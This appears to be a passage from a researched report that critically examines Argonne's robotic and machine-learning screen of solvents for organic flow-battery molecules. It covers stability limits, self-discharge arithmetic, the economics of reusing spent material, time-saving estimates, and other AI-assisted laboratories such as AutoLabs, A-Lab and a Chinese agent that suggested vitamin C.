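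Kumar and colleagues mapped about 60,000 molecules by structural similarity, chose 15 varied solvents and tested them in cells that repeatedly deposit lithium on copper and strip it off again. The best, 1-ethoxy-2-methylpropane, recovered nearly 99% of the lithium in each cycle, even though it does poorly on two of Robertson's three rules because it is an ether with 14 hydrogen atoms and no fluorine. Even 99% is low for a battery without spare lithium, since losing 1% per cycle would leave only about 61% after 50 cycles. The team improved the result by adjusting the formulation. They caution that design rules for one class of solvent may not carry over to another.

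Robertson told Canter that the work on sodium-ion batteries was still to come. Her group plans to measure how well electrolytes resist oxidation and check whether they decompose by a different mechanism from the one in the MPT tests.

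## Whether the results show a fundamental limit on stability

In its announcement, Argonne National Laboratory said that a "fundamental barrier at the molecular level" limits the stability of organic flow batteries, and that the extremely long-lasting charged molecules chemists have been looking for "may be an unrealistic goal". Shkrob was more careful in his interview with the lab, where he described a limit to what the molecules can do "under current conditions". The results support his more careful claim. They suggest that changing the solvent rarely makes a radical cation like MPT's much more stable. They don't show that charged organic molecules in general cannot last, and the best ones in water-based batteries already lose less than 1% a year.

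### From the solvent tests to a limit

The team suspected a barrier before it ran any tests, because years of work on redoxmers had not produced molecules stable enough for the grid. The argument from their results to the claim goes roughly as follows:

1. A charged molecule loses its charge mainly by reacting with the solvent.
2. Most organic solvents react with it in similar ways.
3. Only three of the 188 solvents tested clearly did better than acetonitrile.
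4. So changing the solvent will not make charged molecules last very much longer.
5. Redesigning the molecules has not solved the problem either, so very long-lived ones may be out of reach.

The magnetic resonance tests support the starting assumption for MPT, but it does not hold for every redoxmer. Wurster's blue, for example, decays mainly because its charged molecules react with one another.

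Solvents that react in similar ways can still react at very different rates, because a small change in the energy barrier changes the half-life tenfold. The fully fluorinated anhydride, which has no hydrogen to lose, was one of the three solvents more stable than acetonitrile. This suggests that chemists can at least partly block the usual reaction.

Only three of the 188 solvents tested were good, so good solvents are rare. If the 352 untested candidates were as good on average, they would include five or six more. The true number is probably lower, because the model steered the tests towards promising solvents, but its predictions made the search only two to three times as efficient as a well-designed random trial. A battery needs only one good solvent, so a limit on stability depends on how long the charge lasts in the best one, which neither Argonne nor Canter reports.

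Shkrob also said in his interview that past a certain point "no further improvements were possible". But Robertson and colleagues were still finding promising systems when they stopped. They had therefore reached a limit on what the search could achieve at a reasonable cost, and a cheaper method could raise that limit.

### What the team did not test

The list contained only solvents that the team could buy, and companies have had little reason to sell molecules designed to survive contact with a radical cation. Chemists can also make new solvents, and the traits of the most stable ones in the screen give them some guidance.

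All the tests used one redoxmer, MPT. Adding a bulky group next to its exposed sulphur atom might slow the reaction in every solvent, while a redoxmer that stores more energy might be less stable than MPT in all of them. The screen therefore cannot show whether the limit is higher or lower for other redoxmers.

The team did not test the negatively charged molecules used in half of the battery. Zhang, Walser-Kuntz and colleagues (2023), in *Indolo[2,3‑b]quinoxaline as a Low Reduction Potential and High Stability Anolyte*, explain that high-energy anolytes tend to take protons from their surroundings or bond with the solvent or salt. The best solvents for the two sides may therefore differ. Acetonitrile's triple-bonded group makes its hydrogens harder for a radical cation to remove but easier to lose as protons. An anhydride readily bonds with molecules that donate electrons, so it could stay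 stable with charged MPT but break down quickly with a charged anolyte.

The salt and the temperature matter too. JCESR suggests that changing the salt or the solvent could reduce the loss of charge, and the choice of counter-ion alone made a tenfold difference for a close relative of MPT. A reaction with an activation energy of 80 to 110 kilojoules per mole runs about 10 to 25 times slower at 5 °C than at 25 °C, so chilling the tanks could extend a half-life of 500 hours to at least 5,000. But chilling would also use energy, thicken the liquid and probably make the redoxmer less soluble. At 45 °C, the same reaction would run 8 to 16 times faster than at 25 °C, which would be a problem in hot places.

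### Thirty-one years or half a day

How serious the limit is depends on how long the charge has to last. Suppose a liquid is always charged, every reaction destroys a redoxmer for good, and the owner will accept a loss of 20% in ten years. The half-life must then be

10 years × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.8) = 10 × 0.693 ÷ 0.223 ≈ 31 years,

or about 272,000 hours. If the molecules are charged only half of the time, about 15 years is enough. Acetonitrile's 500 hours, which is a minimum, falls short of 31 years by a factor of more than 500. Even the 3,882 hours that Fang and colleagues measured for their longest-lived relative of Wurster's blue falls short by a factor of 70.

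The gap looks smaller in terms of energy. Lengthening a half-life from 500 hours to 31 years requires raising the reaction's energy barrier by about 16 kilojoules per mole. Moving fluorine onto the neighbouring carbon strengthens a carbon–hydrogen bond in ethane by 25 kilojoules per mole, and perhaps half of that would carry over to the barrier. Raising the barrier by 16 is hard, but no general law of chemistry rules it out.

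A battery that charges and empties every day has to hold each charge for only about half a day. The following table shows how much charge the liquid would lose in storage, assuming simple exponential decay:

| Half-life | Lost in 12 hours | Lost in 100 hours | Lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 8% | 50% | Nearly all |
| 500 hours | 1.6% | 13% | 95% |
| 5,000 hours | 0.2% | 1.4% | 26% |
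| 31 years | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

To lose no more than 1% of the charge in 12 hours, the liquid needs a half-life of about 830 hours. Acetonitrile may already provide that, so the loss of stored energy is tolerable for daily use. Storing summer electricity for the winter would take a far longer half-life. Whether the battery lasts ten years depends on what happens to the molecules that lose their charge.

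### Self-discharge and permanent loss

When neutralization restores the original redoxmer, the battery loses energy but no redoxmer. Engineers call this self-discharge. Decomposition, however, permanently reduces how much charge the battery can hold.

Argonne National Laboratory conflates the loss of charge with the loss of storage capacity in its announcement. It says that a charged molecule typically cannot recover its charge once it has reacted, and that such reactions make the materials degrade and lose storage capacity. The first claim is correct, but the loss of capacity doesn't follow from it. In the same announcement, Robertson says that the charged molecules were "getting neutralized". Zhang and colleagues found with their dialkoxyarenes that neutralization hardly shortens the cycle life.

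The requirement for a ten-year battery therefore depends on the fraction of reactions that destroy the redoxmer. With molecules charged half of the time,

half-life needed = fraction destroyed × 15.5 years.

The worst solution of MEEPT, the close relative of MPT, lost 88% of its charged molecules but only about 10% of its redoxmer. At that ratio, roughly one reaction in nine destroys the redoxmer, and the battery would need charged molecules with a half-life of about 15,000 hours. If their half-life were 500 hours, no more than one reaction in 270 could be destructive.

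For MPT itself, the fraction is uncertain. In the simplest version of its reaction with acetonitrile, half of the charged molecules immediately return to neutral MPT and the other half become sulfonium ions. Some of these ions later turn back into MPT. If none did, the fraction would be a half, and the battery would need a half-life of nearly eight years. If all did, the redoxmer would not limit the battery's life.

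But even if all the redoxmer were recovered, the battery would still use up its solvent. A liquid with 0.4 moles of redoxmer per litre, a half-life of 500 hours and 12 hours of storage a day would lose about 0.0066 moles of charge per litre every day, or 24 moles in ten years. If each damaged solvent molecule accounts for two lost charges, as in the simplest reaction, the battery would consume 12 moles of acetonitrile per litre, nearly two-thirds of the solvent. It would also produce a great deal of acid. Keeping the damage to 5% of the solvent would take a half-life of roughly 6,000 hours. This is the strongest reason to take Argonne's barrier seriously in a battery that runs every day.

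Self-discharge also puts the two sides out of balance. If the catholyte loses charge faster than the anolyte, some anolyte molecules are still charged when the catholyte is fully discharged. During the next charge, the anolyte reaches full charge first and the catholyte stays partly uncharged. The operator would have to remove the surplus electrons with an oxidizing agent or a separate electrochemical cell.

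A radical cation can even disappear without much loss of capacity. Tracy, Broderick and Toste (2024), in *Development of the Squaramide Scaffold for High Potential and Multielectron Catholytes*, studied catholytes built around a ring of four carbon atoms. In one test, the capacity fell from 65% to 59% of the theoretical maximum over nine cycles and then rose to 77%. By the end, almost none of the original molecule was left because its radical cations had joined in pairs, which stored charge well. Another group had given up on a very similar molecule because its radical cation had a half-life of about five hours. Argonne's plate readers could not have distinguished a harmless change like this from real damage.

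### Redoxmers that last longer in organic solvents

The Argonne study varied the solvent and kept the redoxmer fixed. Chemists who kept the solvent fixed and changed the redoxmer have made larger gains than any the announcement reports. Fang and colleagues raised the half-life of Wurster's blue from 16.5 to 3,882 hours, a factor of 235, by redesigning the molecule. Shkrob was a lead author of that study and Robertson was a co-author, so both knew how much redesigning the molecule could achieve.

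More durable molecules often store less energy, but not always. The benzene rings that made Wurster's blue last longer also raised the voltage at which it gives up its electron by more than 0.25 V, although the first version with these rings was barely soluble.

Fang and colleagues then tested the longest-lived molecule in a flow cell with the same redoxmer on both sides. The cell lost 6% of its capacity over 90 days and 7,300 cycles of about 18 minutes each. They regularly replaced evaporated acetonitrile and remixed the liquids, so some of the remaining loss may have come from the cell rather than the molecule. A similar cell at 0.5 moles per litre, close to a practical concentration, lost 7.5% in 32.5 days. The molecule also survived 200 cycles in air, which is rare for a radical ion.

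The chemists could not find an anolyte as stable as the catholyte that would give a full battery more than 1 V. When they paired the catholyte with the anolyte 2,1,3-benzothiadiazole, the battery lost capacity continuously over 160 cycles. They mainly blamed the charged anolyte, so a better solvent for the catholyte would not have fixed that battery.

Anolytes have improved too. Zhang, Walser-Kuntz and colleagues designed one with several fused rings, which spread the added electron over a larger area and make it less reactive. Spreading the electron usually lowers the battery's voltage, so they included a nitrogen atom that pushes electrons into the rings to offset this. When cycled in an H-cell, a small cell with two chambers of standing liquid, the first version lost 9.2% of its capacity in 47 hours. Phenazine, an older anolyte with three fused rings, lost 26% in 36 hours. After the chemists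 added two side groups, the new molecule lost only 0.14% in 49.5 hours, about one-seventieth of the first version's rate.

They paired this anolyte with MEEPT in a 2.3 V flow battery, which lost 4.2% in 75 hours, 20 times the rate in the H-cell. A flow battery has a second redoxmer, and molecules can leak from one side to the other, so good results for a single molecule may not carry over to a flow battery.

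Some losses in such batteries are reversible. Tracy and colleagues paired their most stable catholyte with a pyridinium anolyte in a 1.58 V flow battery. After 51 hours of cycling and two rounds of evening out the liquids on the two sides, the battery delivered 99% of its peak capacity. They concluded that uneven concentrations had caused the earlier losses and that the redoxmers had not decomposed. A second catholyte, with a considerably higher voltage than phenothiazines reach, showed negligible loss in 29 hours. Both tests were short, though. A liquid with a half-life of 500 hours loses only 4% of its charge in 29 hours of continuous storage, so the 29-hour result cannot rule out a limit of several hundred hours.

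Argonne's claim covers only organic molecules, so inorganic ones might still be stable in the same solvents. In *Stable, Impermeable Hexacyanoferrate Anolyte for Nonaqueous Redox Flow Batteries* (2024), Zhao, Bheemireddy and colleagues, including Robertson and Shkrob, adapted an iron compound from water-based batteries for use in these solvents. Such an anolyte could avoid the instability of charged organic anolytes, but the catholyte would still need a stable solvent.

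### Organic molecules that last longer in water

The strongest evidence against a general limit comes from water-based batteries. Fell and Aziz (2022), in *Redox Flow*, report that the most stable organic molecules in such batteries degrade by less than 1% a year. A battery that may lose 20% over ten years can lose about 2.2% a year. These molecules are anthraquinones, which work on the battery's negative side. In alkaline water, each molecule takes up two electrons, so the fully charged form has no unpaired electron and avoids many of the reactions that destroy radicals.

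The rates in the next table come from very different tests, and the last column simply extends each one.

| Test | Liquid | Measured loss of capacity | Time to lose 20% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest-lived relative of Wurster's blue, flow cell | Organic | 6% in 90 days | 11 months |
| Fused-ring anolyte, H-cell | Organic | 0.14% in 49.5 hours | 11 months |
| The same anolyte with MEEPT, full flow battery | Organic | 4.2% in 75 hours | 16 days |
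| New cinnoline anolyte, cycled against an iron compound | Water | 0.54% per day | 6 weeks |
| Most stable molecules cited by Fell and Aziz | Water | Under 1% per year | Over 22 years |

Extrapolating from two days of H-cell data to 11 months is risky, because a slow reaction may not show up in so short a test. Fell and Aziz face a similar difficulty with their best molecules. They propose measuring charge more precisely and testing at higher temperatures, which speed up the decay, so that chemists don't have to wait many months for a result.

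The cinnoline in the table shows that a new water-based molecule can still be much less stable than the record holder. Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*, designed it with Discovery, an AI system from Microsoft that proposes molecules and interprets experiments. They mainly wanted a higher voltage. Their first molecule raised the voltage by 130 millivolts but released its charge unevenly, probably because it paired with potassium ions. Discovery recommended a different side group, and the resulting molecule worked better and kept 90 millivolts of the gain. Its loss of 0.54% a day is nearly 90 times the maximum for a battery meant to last ten years.

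Fell and Aziz find that calendar life rather than cycle life limits organic molecules in water too, so slow reactions during storage are a problem in both kinds of battery. Water also restricts the voltage. A molecule that lasts for decades in a low-voltage battery disproves the broadest reading of Argonne's claim, that very long-lived charged organic molecules are unrealistic in any flow battery, but it doesn't prove that one can last as long in a high-voltage battery.

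Phenothiazines, the family that includes MPT, can also work in water. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Highly Water-Soluble Phenothiazine-Based Quaternary Ammonium Salt Organic Cathode Materials*, attached charged groups to phenothiazines and made one that dissolves at 2.69 moles per litre. This is several times the usual concentration in organic solvents and could make up for a lower voltage. They note that organic catholytes for water-based batteries often have poor cycling stability, so the positive side may be harder to make as stable as the anthraquinones.

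### Selling used redoxmers as herbicides or feedstock

Argonne National Laboratory suggests that if long lifetimes can't be achieved, operators could use organic materials in batteries for a limited time and then reuse them, for example as agricultural herbicides or as materials for the chemical industry. It doesn't name a molecule, buyer or price.

The idea has some chemical basis. Methyl viologen, a common anolyte in water-based flow batteries, is the active part of the herbicide paraquat. It kills plants by taking up electrons and passing them to oxygen, and it is useful in a battery because it accepts electrons readily. But paraquat is very poisonous to people, and the European Union has banned it. Phenothiazine, the parent of MPT, was once used as an insecticide and a livestock medicine, and chemical manufacturers use it to keep stored acrylic compounds from hardening. MPT has an extra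 methyl group, so it would need its own tests or further processing before it could replace phenothiazine.

The quantities are awkward. At 2.2 V, storing one kilowatt-hour takes about 17 moles of catholyte, or 3.6 kilograms of MPT, dissolved at 0.4 moles per litre in roughly 33 kilograms of acetonitrile. A buyer would receive mostly solvent, mixed with salt and decay products, and would have to separate them. Herbicide makers would also have to meet legal limits on impurities. Batteries holding 100 gigawatt-hours would contain about 360,000 tonnes of MPT, which is more than farmers worldwide use of almost any single herbicide in a year.

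Frequent replacement would also be expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that the catholyte costs $5 per kilogram and lasts two years. Each fill costs $18 per kilowatt-hour, so the ten fills needed over a battery's 20-year life cost $180 per kilowatt-hour. If buyers pay half the original price for the used material, the net cost is still $90, five times the cost of a single fill that lasts 20 years. These figures exclude the solvent, the salt, the anolyte and the cost of separating them.

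The plan also works only if the redoxmer survives, since a mixture of fragments would sell for little. But a redoxmer that survives can store charge again, so if neutralization has mainly damaged the solvent, the operator could recover the redoxmer, dissolve it in fresh solvent and reuse it in the battery. Selling it would make sense only if a buyer offered more than it was worth in the battery.

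## How much time automation and AI saved

Argonne National Laboratory estimates that the 6,000 experiments would have taken five to eight years by traditional means. The team finished them in five months, 12 to 19 times as fast. Argonne did not explain the estimate in its announcement, but a rough check against other figures from the project suggests that it is reasonable and that almost all of the saving came from measuring hundreds of samples at once. Machine learning made a smaller contribution, which the estimate does not include.

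### Checking the five-to-eight-year estimate

The robotic line ran about 1,200 experiments a month. The group's earlier project with electron paramagnetic resonance took four months to run 15. The robotic line was therefore about 320 times as fast, far more than the claimed 12 to 19 times. At the earlier rate, 6,000 experiments would have taken 133 years.

Nobody would have made 6,000 resonance measurements, because each one provides much more information than a single well. A well shows only a fading colour, and it may hold a repeat, a control or one of several doses of the same solvent. The team used about 32 wells per solvent, while a traditional study might have relied on one or two good measurements.

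It is fairer to count solvents. The robots got through 188 in five months, or about 38 a month:

| What is compared | Robotic line | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments per month | 1,200 | 3.75 | 320 times |
| Solvents per month, if the older method measures each once | 38 | 3.75 | 10 times |
| Solvents per month, if the older method measures each twice | 38 | 1.9 | 20 times |
| Argonne's estimate for the whole campaign | 5 months | 60 to 96 months | 12 to 19 times |

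Argonne's range falls between the second and third rows. The laboratory may have assumed a different method, such as sealed cuvettes. A chemist who filled three to five cuvettes every working day and measured them one at a time would also finish 6,000 experiments in five to eight years.

Most of the gain came from the plate readers, which are standard equipment in biomedical laboratories and use no AI. They followed up to 768 samples in the time the older instrument spent on one or two. They did not speed up the chemistry, since a charged molecule decays no faster in a well than in a tube.

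The liquid-handling robot probably saved weeks rather than years. If a chemist needed a minute per well, filling all 6,000 by hand would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The robot's greater value may have been consistency. The wells fill about 16 plates, and at that pace the first sample on each plate would have been reacting for more than six hours before the chemist filled the last.

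Argonne's estimate concerns elapsed time, not labour. The announcement and the journal paper together credit 14 people. If all of them had worked on the study full time for five months, they would have put in 70 person-months, compared with 60 to 96 for a single chemist working for five to eight years. Most of the 14 surely spent only part of their time on it, so the project probably did save labour, but by much less than a factor of 12 to 19.

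The five months also appear to cover only the experiments, not the development of the line. The gas chromatography trial alone lasted 50 days, after which the team gave up on using the method for large-scale screening. A laboratory that wants to answer only one question has to count all of that development time, but a laboratory that reuses the line can spread it over many studies.

### What the algorithm added

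The 12- to 19-fold estimate compares two ways of running the same 6,000 experiments, so it doesn't include the time machine learning saved by reducing the number of experiments the team had to run.

The algorithm's acceleration factor was only 2 to 3. It saved at most about nine months on this list, the time needed to test the 352 remaining candidates at 38 solvents a month. It saved that much only if its predictions were good enough to replace the tests.

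If the two savings multiply, the combined saving is a factor of 24 to 58. But the factor of 2 to 3 comes from comparing the algorithm with a well-designed random trial, and an experienced chemist would not have chosen at random. After a few long-chain nitriles had failed, for example, most chemists would have stopped buying them. The algorithm probably had a smaller advantage over a chemist with the same plate readers than over random selection, though Robertson and colleagues give no figure.

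In the announcement, Kawtar Hafidi, who heads physical sciences and engineering at Argonne, credits AI and robotics together for replacing years of trial and error with rapid breakthroughs. In this study, the plate readers and the robot could have cut the work from years to months without any machine learning. A team that tested 188 sensibly chosen solvents on the same equipment would have finished about as quickly, but it would probably have found fewer good ones.

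### What took up the rest of the five months

Five months is about 22 weeks, but the two readers could have handled 6,000 samples in eight weeks, and a single reader could have done so in 16. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), where Noh and colleagues ran their solubility search, has set a goal that only the physical or biological process under study should limit the pace of discovery in autonomous laboratories (PNNL, 2026), whereas the supply of chemicals limited it at Argonne.

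At full speed, the readers could have handled about 24 new solvents a week, but the team sourced and prepared only about seven a week, or about 150 chemicals over the campaign. It had to buy more than half of them, often from small vendors. Robertson and colleagues call the logistics of sourcing "the ultimate limitation of the throughput".

Active learning can make buying chemicals harder. A team with a fixed list can order everything on the first day, but when a model chooses each batch from the latest results, the team must wait for those results before ordering. The instruments may then sit idle until the chemicals arrive. Ordering all 540 candidates in advance would have avoided the wait but lost much of the saving.

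The 32 wells for an average solvent held 82 microlitres each, or less than three millilitres in total. A person still had to find a supplier, order a bottle and remove the dissolved air from the solvent, and the work per bottle is about the same whether the robot will use three millilitres or three litres. Chemists usually remove the air by bubbling an inert gas through the liquid, or by repeatedly freezing it, pumping off the gas and thawing it.

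Laboratories that search for the best mixture need much less of this work. *BRINE* (2025) describes a low-cost self-driving laboratory that searches mixtures of several components for the most conductive electrolyte. Its robot can make a new candidate by changing the proportions, so a few bottles are enough for a long search.

### More machines and more manual work

Robertson and colleagues conclude that "the digital component is often the easiest part" of such a project. They list the jobs that people still mostly do in automated laboratories: buying and restocking chemicals, checking their quality, preparing samples, washing labware and disposing of waste. The amount of this work increases as robots run more experiments.

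The group's older method was slow but needed little attention once a sample was in the instrument. The new line needed fresh chemicals every week, a schedule that Robertson and colleagues call "punishing". They warn that partial automation can raise labour costs and tire out staff. They compare today's laboratories to the early industrial revolution, when machines often increased the demand for unskilled labour.

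This is one team's experience, and the paper has no figures for hours or costs. But the complaint is credible because it comes from people who built such a laboratory and had good reason to present it as a success. It is also consistent with the speed of the readers, which could work about three times as fast as the team could supply them.

### How autonomous the laboratory was

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of automated laboratory. Robotic laboratories repeat steps people fixed in advance. Self-driving laboratories use each result to choose later experiments. Dark laboratories are meant to run for long periods and deal with their own faults. Agentic systems turn a scientific goal into a plan and carry it out with software tools and instruments.

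Argonne's line counts as self-driving because machine learning used the results to guide the choice of solvents. But that describes only part of the work:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing MPT and drawing up the list of 540 candidates | Chemists |
| Designing the test and finding plates that the solvents would not dissolve | Chemists |
| Buying the chemicals and removing the air | People, by hand |
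| Mixing the samples and filling the plates | Robot |
| Measuring the colour and calculating decay rates | Plate readers and software |
| Predicting how untested solvents would behave | Machine learning |
| Choosing the next solvents | Machine learning, from the chemists' list |
| Identifying the reactions that destroy the charge | Chemists, with magnetic resonance |
| Deciding when to stop | Chemists |

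The machines did the repetitive work in the middle of the process, while people made the decisions that most affected the conclusion, including which redoxmer to test, which solvents to leave out and when to stop. Robertson and colleagues describe a gap between the hope for a closed loop, in which results lead to new experiments without human help, and the realities of chemical discovery.

Other laboratories at Argonne are also at an early stage. In 2026 one robot arm in RAPID-200 was making and testing filtration membranes, while RAPID-350, a biology laboratory, was looking for peptides that kill antibiotic-resistant microbes. Argonne National Laboratory says such platforms could speed up discovery by tens to hundreds of times, but in the same article it says the whole system is not yet faster than a human scientist. The battery study shows how a laboratory can be hundreds of times faster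 at one step and still spend most of its time waiting for another.

### Programming the robot

At PNNL, the delay came earlier, when scientists had to give a robot its instructions. The laboratory's Big Kahuna robot mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples, and lets researchers run 5 to 10 times more experiments than they could by hand. But PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that a scientist and an engineer can take weeks to set up one experiment.

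*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this translation. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language. A supervising language model passes parts of the job to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating, and write out the procedure. Another model then checks the result for mistakes. Conventional code converts the final procedure into the robot's file format. The researchers found this code reliable, whereas a language model might make errors and would cost more to run on such long files.

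The researchers tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, which ranged from a simple set of calibration samples to a timed synthesis on two plates and included a set of battery electrolytes with three lithium salts. The choice of language model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, cut errors in the chemical amounts by more than 85% in complex tasks. Both models were well behind the best available by late 2026, so a version with a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

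PNNL reports that AutoLabs translated all five experiments. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the robot's software loaded the instructions for the first four every time but had occasional trouble with the fifth, and that the physical robot fully carried out only two of the five. An expert working with the system improved the results but still missed some errors, including an unplanned delay that ruined a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the system's questions got less accurate results than the system did alone.

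AutoLabs could save weeks for a laboratory that often changes its procedures. It would have helped Argonne less, because the team repeated nearly the same procedure for months. PNNL also has a closed-loop system for making flow-battery molecules that runs reactions, analyses them and proposes the next ones. Programs of this kind don't shorten the wait for chemicals ordered from small vendors.

### When a robot gets it wrong

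The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is closer to a dark laboratory than Argonne's line is. Its robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays through the night, while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. Sisson (2026) reports in the *Scientific American* article *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But it stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The system then alerts a graduate student, who may have to log in from bed and try to fix the problem remotely, using the laboratory's cameras.

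*AgentChemist* (2026) describes a system designed to handle more of these irregular situations. It monitors a reaction as it happens and adjusts its next step. The demonstrations were titrations and the weighing of solids, a task that Argonne's liquid-handling robot could not do. The system ran for up to eight hours without human help, but a plate of stable battery solvents needs about a week.

Wrong conclusions are harder to notice than mechanical faults such as jammed racks. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that its laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

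Argonne's study is more at risk of the opposite error, rejecting a good solvent. Chemists have reason to check a claim that someone has made a new material, but few will recheck a solvent that a robot has rejected. The team retested only the solvents that reacted slowly in small doses, so it could have rejected a good solvent at the start because the bottle was impure. Such mistakes would make good solvents look rarer than they are. The older method would be well suited to checking for them, since at its usual pace it could test ten of the rejected solvents in under three months.

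According to Labcompare's *In 5 Years, Federal Lab Wants AI to Influence Every Experiment*, the system at PNNL's new autonomous research centre will include checkpoints where human scientists have to sign off. These will take some time, but much less than following up a false result.

### Vitamin C in a flow battery

At Argonne, people supplied the candidates and software helped decide the order of the tests. *AI提出给电池加维生素C，打破人类思维定式，助我国科学家取得突破* (2026), an article from Shanghai Observer (上观新闻), describes a Chinese project in which an AI agent supplied the candidate, suggesting vitamin C as an additive for iron-chromium batteries. This other kind of flow battery stores energy in iron and chromium ions dissolved in water rather than in an organic solvent.

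The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China University of Petroleum in Beijing developed the agent with data from the university and a battery company. In late 2025 the researchers asked it for additives that would widen the battery's working range, increase the energy it stores and lower its cost. The agent searched the scientific literature, linked the properties of substances to the battery's requirements, and narrowed hundreds of thousands of candidates to a short list with vitamin C at the top.

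Gu Qinying, the team's AI specialist, and Zhou Tianhang, its chemical engineer, found the suggestion hard to believe. They had some reason to doubt it, because vitamin C readily gives electrons to the charged form of iron and could discharge part of the battery. But it worked when they tried it. They say vitamin C's antioxidant properties keep the metal ions in the right charge states, while its oxygen-containing groups influence the reactions at the electrode. The battery then performs well over a wider range of temperatures.

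The researchers used several more rounds of AI suggestions and laboratory tests to settle the amount of vitamin C, the ratio of iron to chromium and the other ingredients. Power-storage stations in Henan and Guangdong provinces now use the new liquid. The article reports 5% more storage capacity, 3.5% better energy efficiency in the cell stack and 20% lower costs. These gains come from the whole recipe, so vitamin C's share is unclear. The article also doesn't estimate how long finding the additive would have taken without AI.

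The Shanghai agent proposed a substance that the researchers had not considered, whereas Argonne's algorithm could only rank solvents that chemists had already listed. People did the experiments in Shanghai too, but the substance happened to be cheap and available from any chemical supplier, so they did not have to spend months finding it.

Speeding up one stage of research may just move the bottleneck to another. For example, AI that produces good ideas faster can leave laboratories with more to test. Argonne had largely automated its measurements, and its bottleneck moved to buying and preparing the chemicals.
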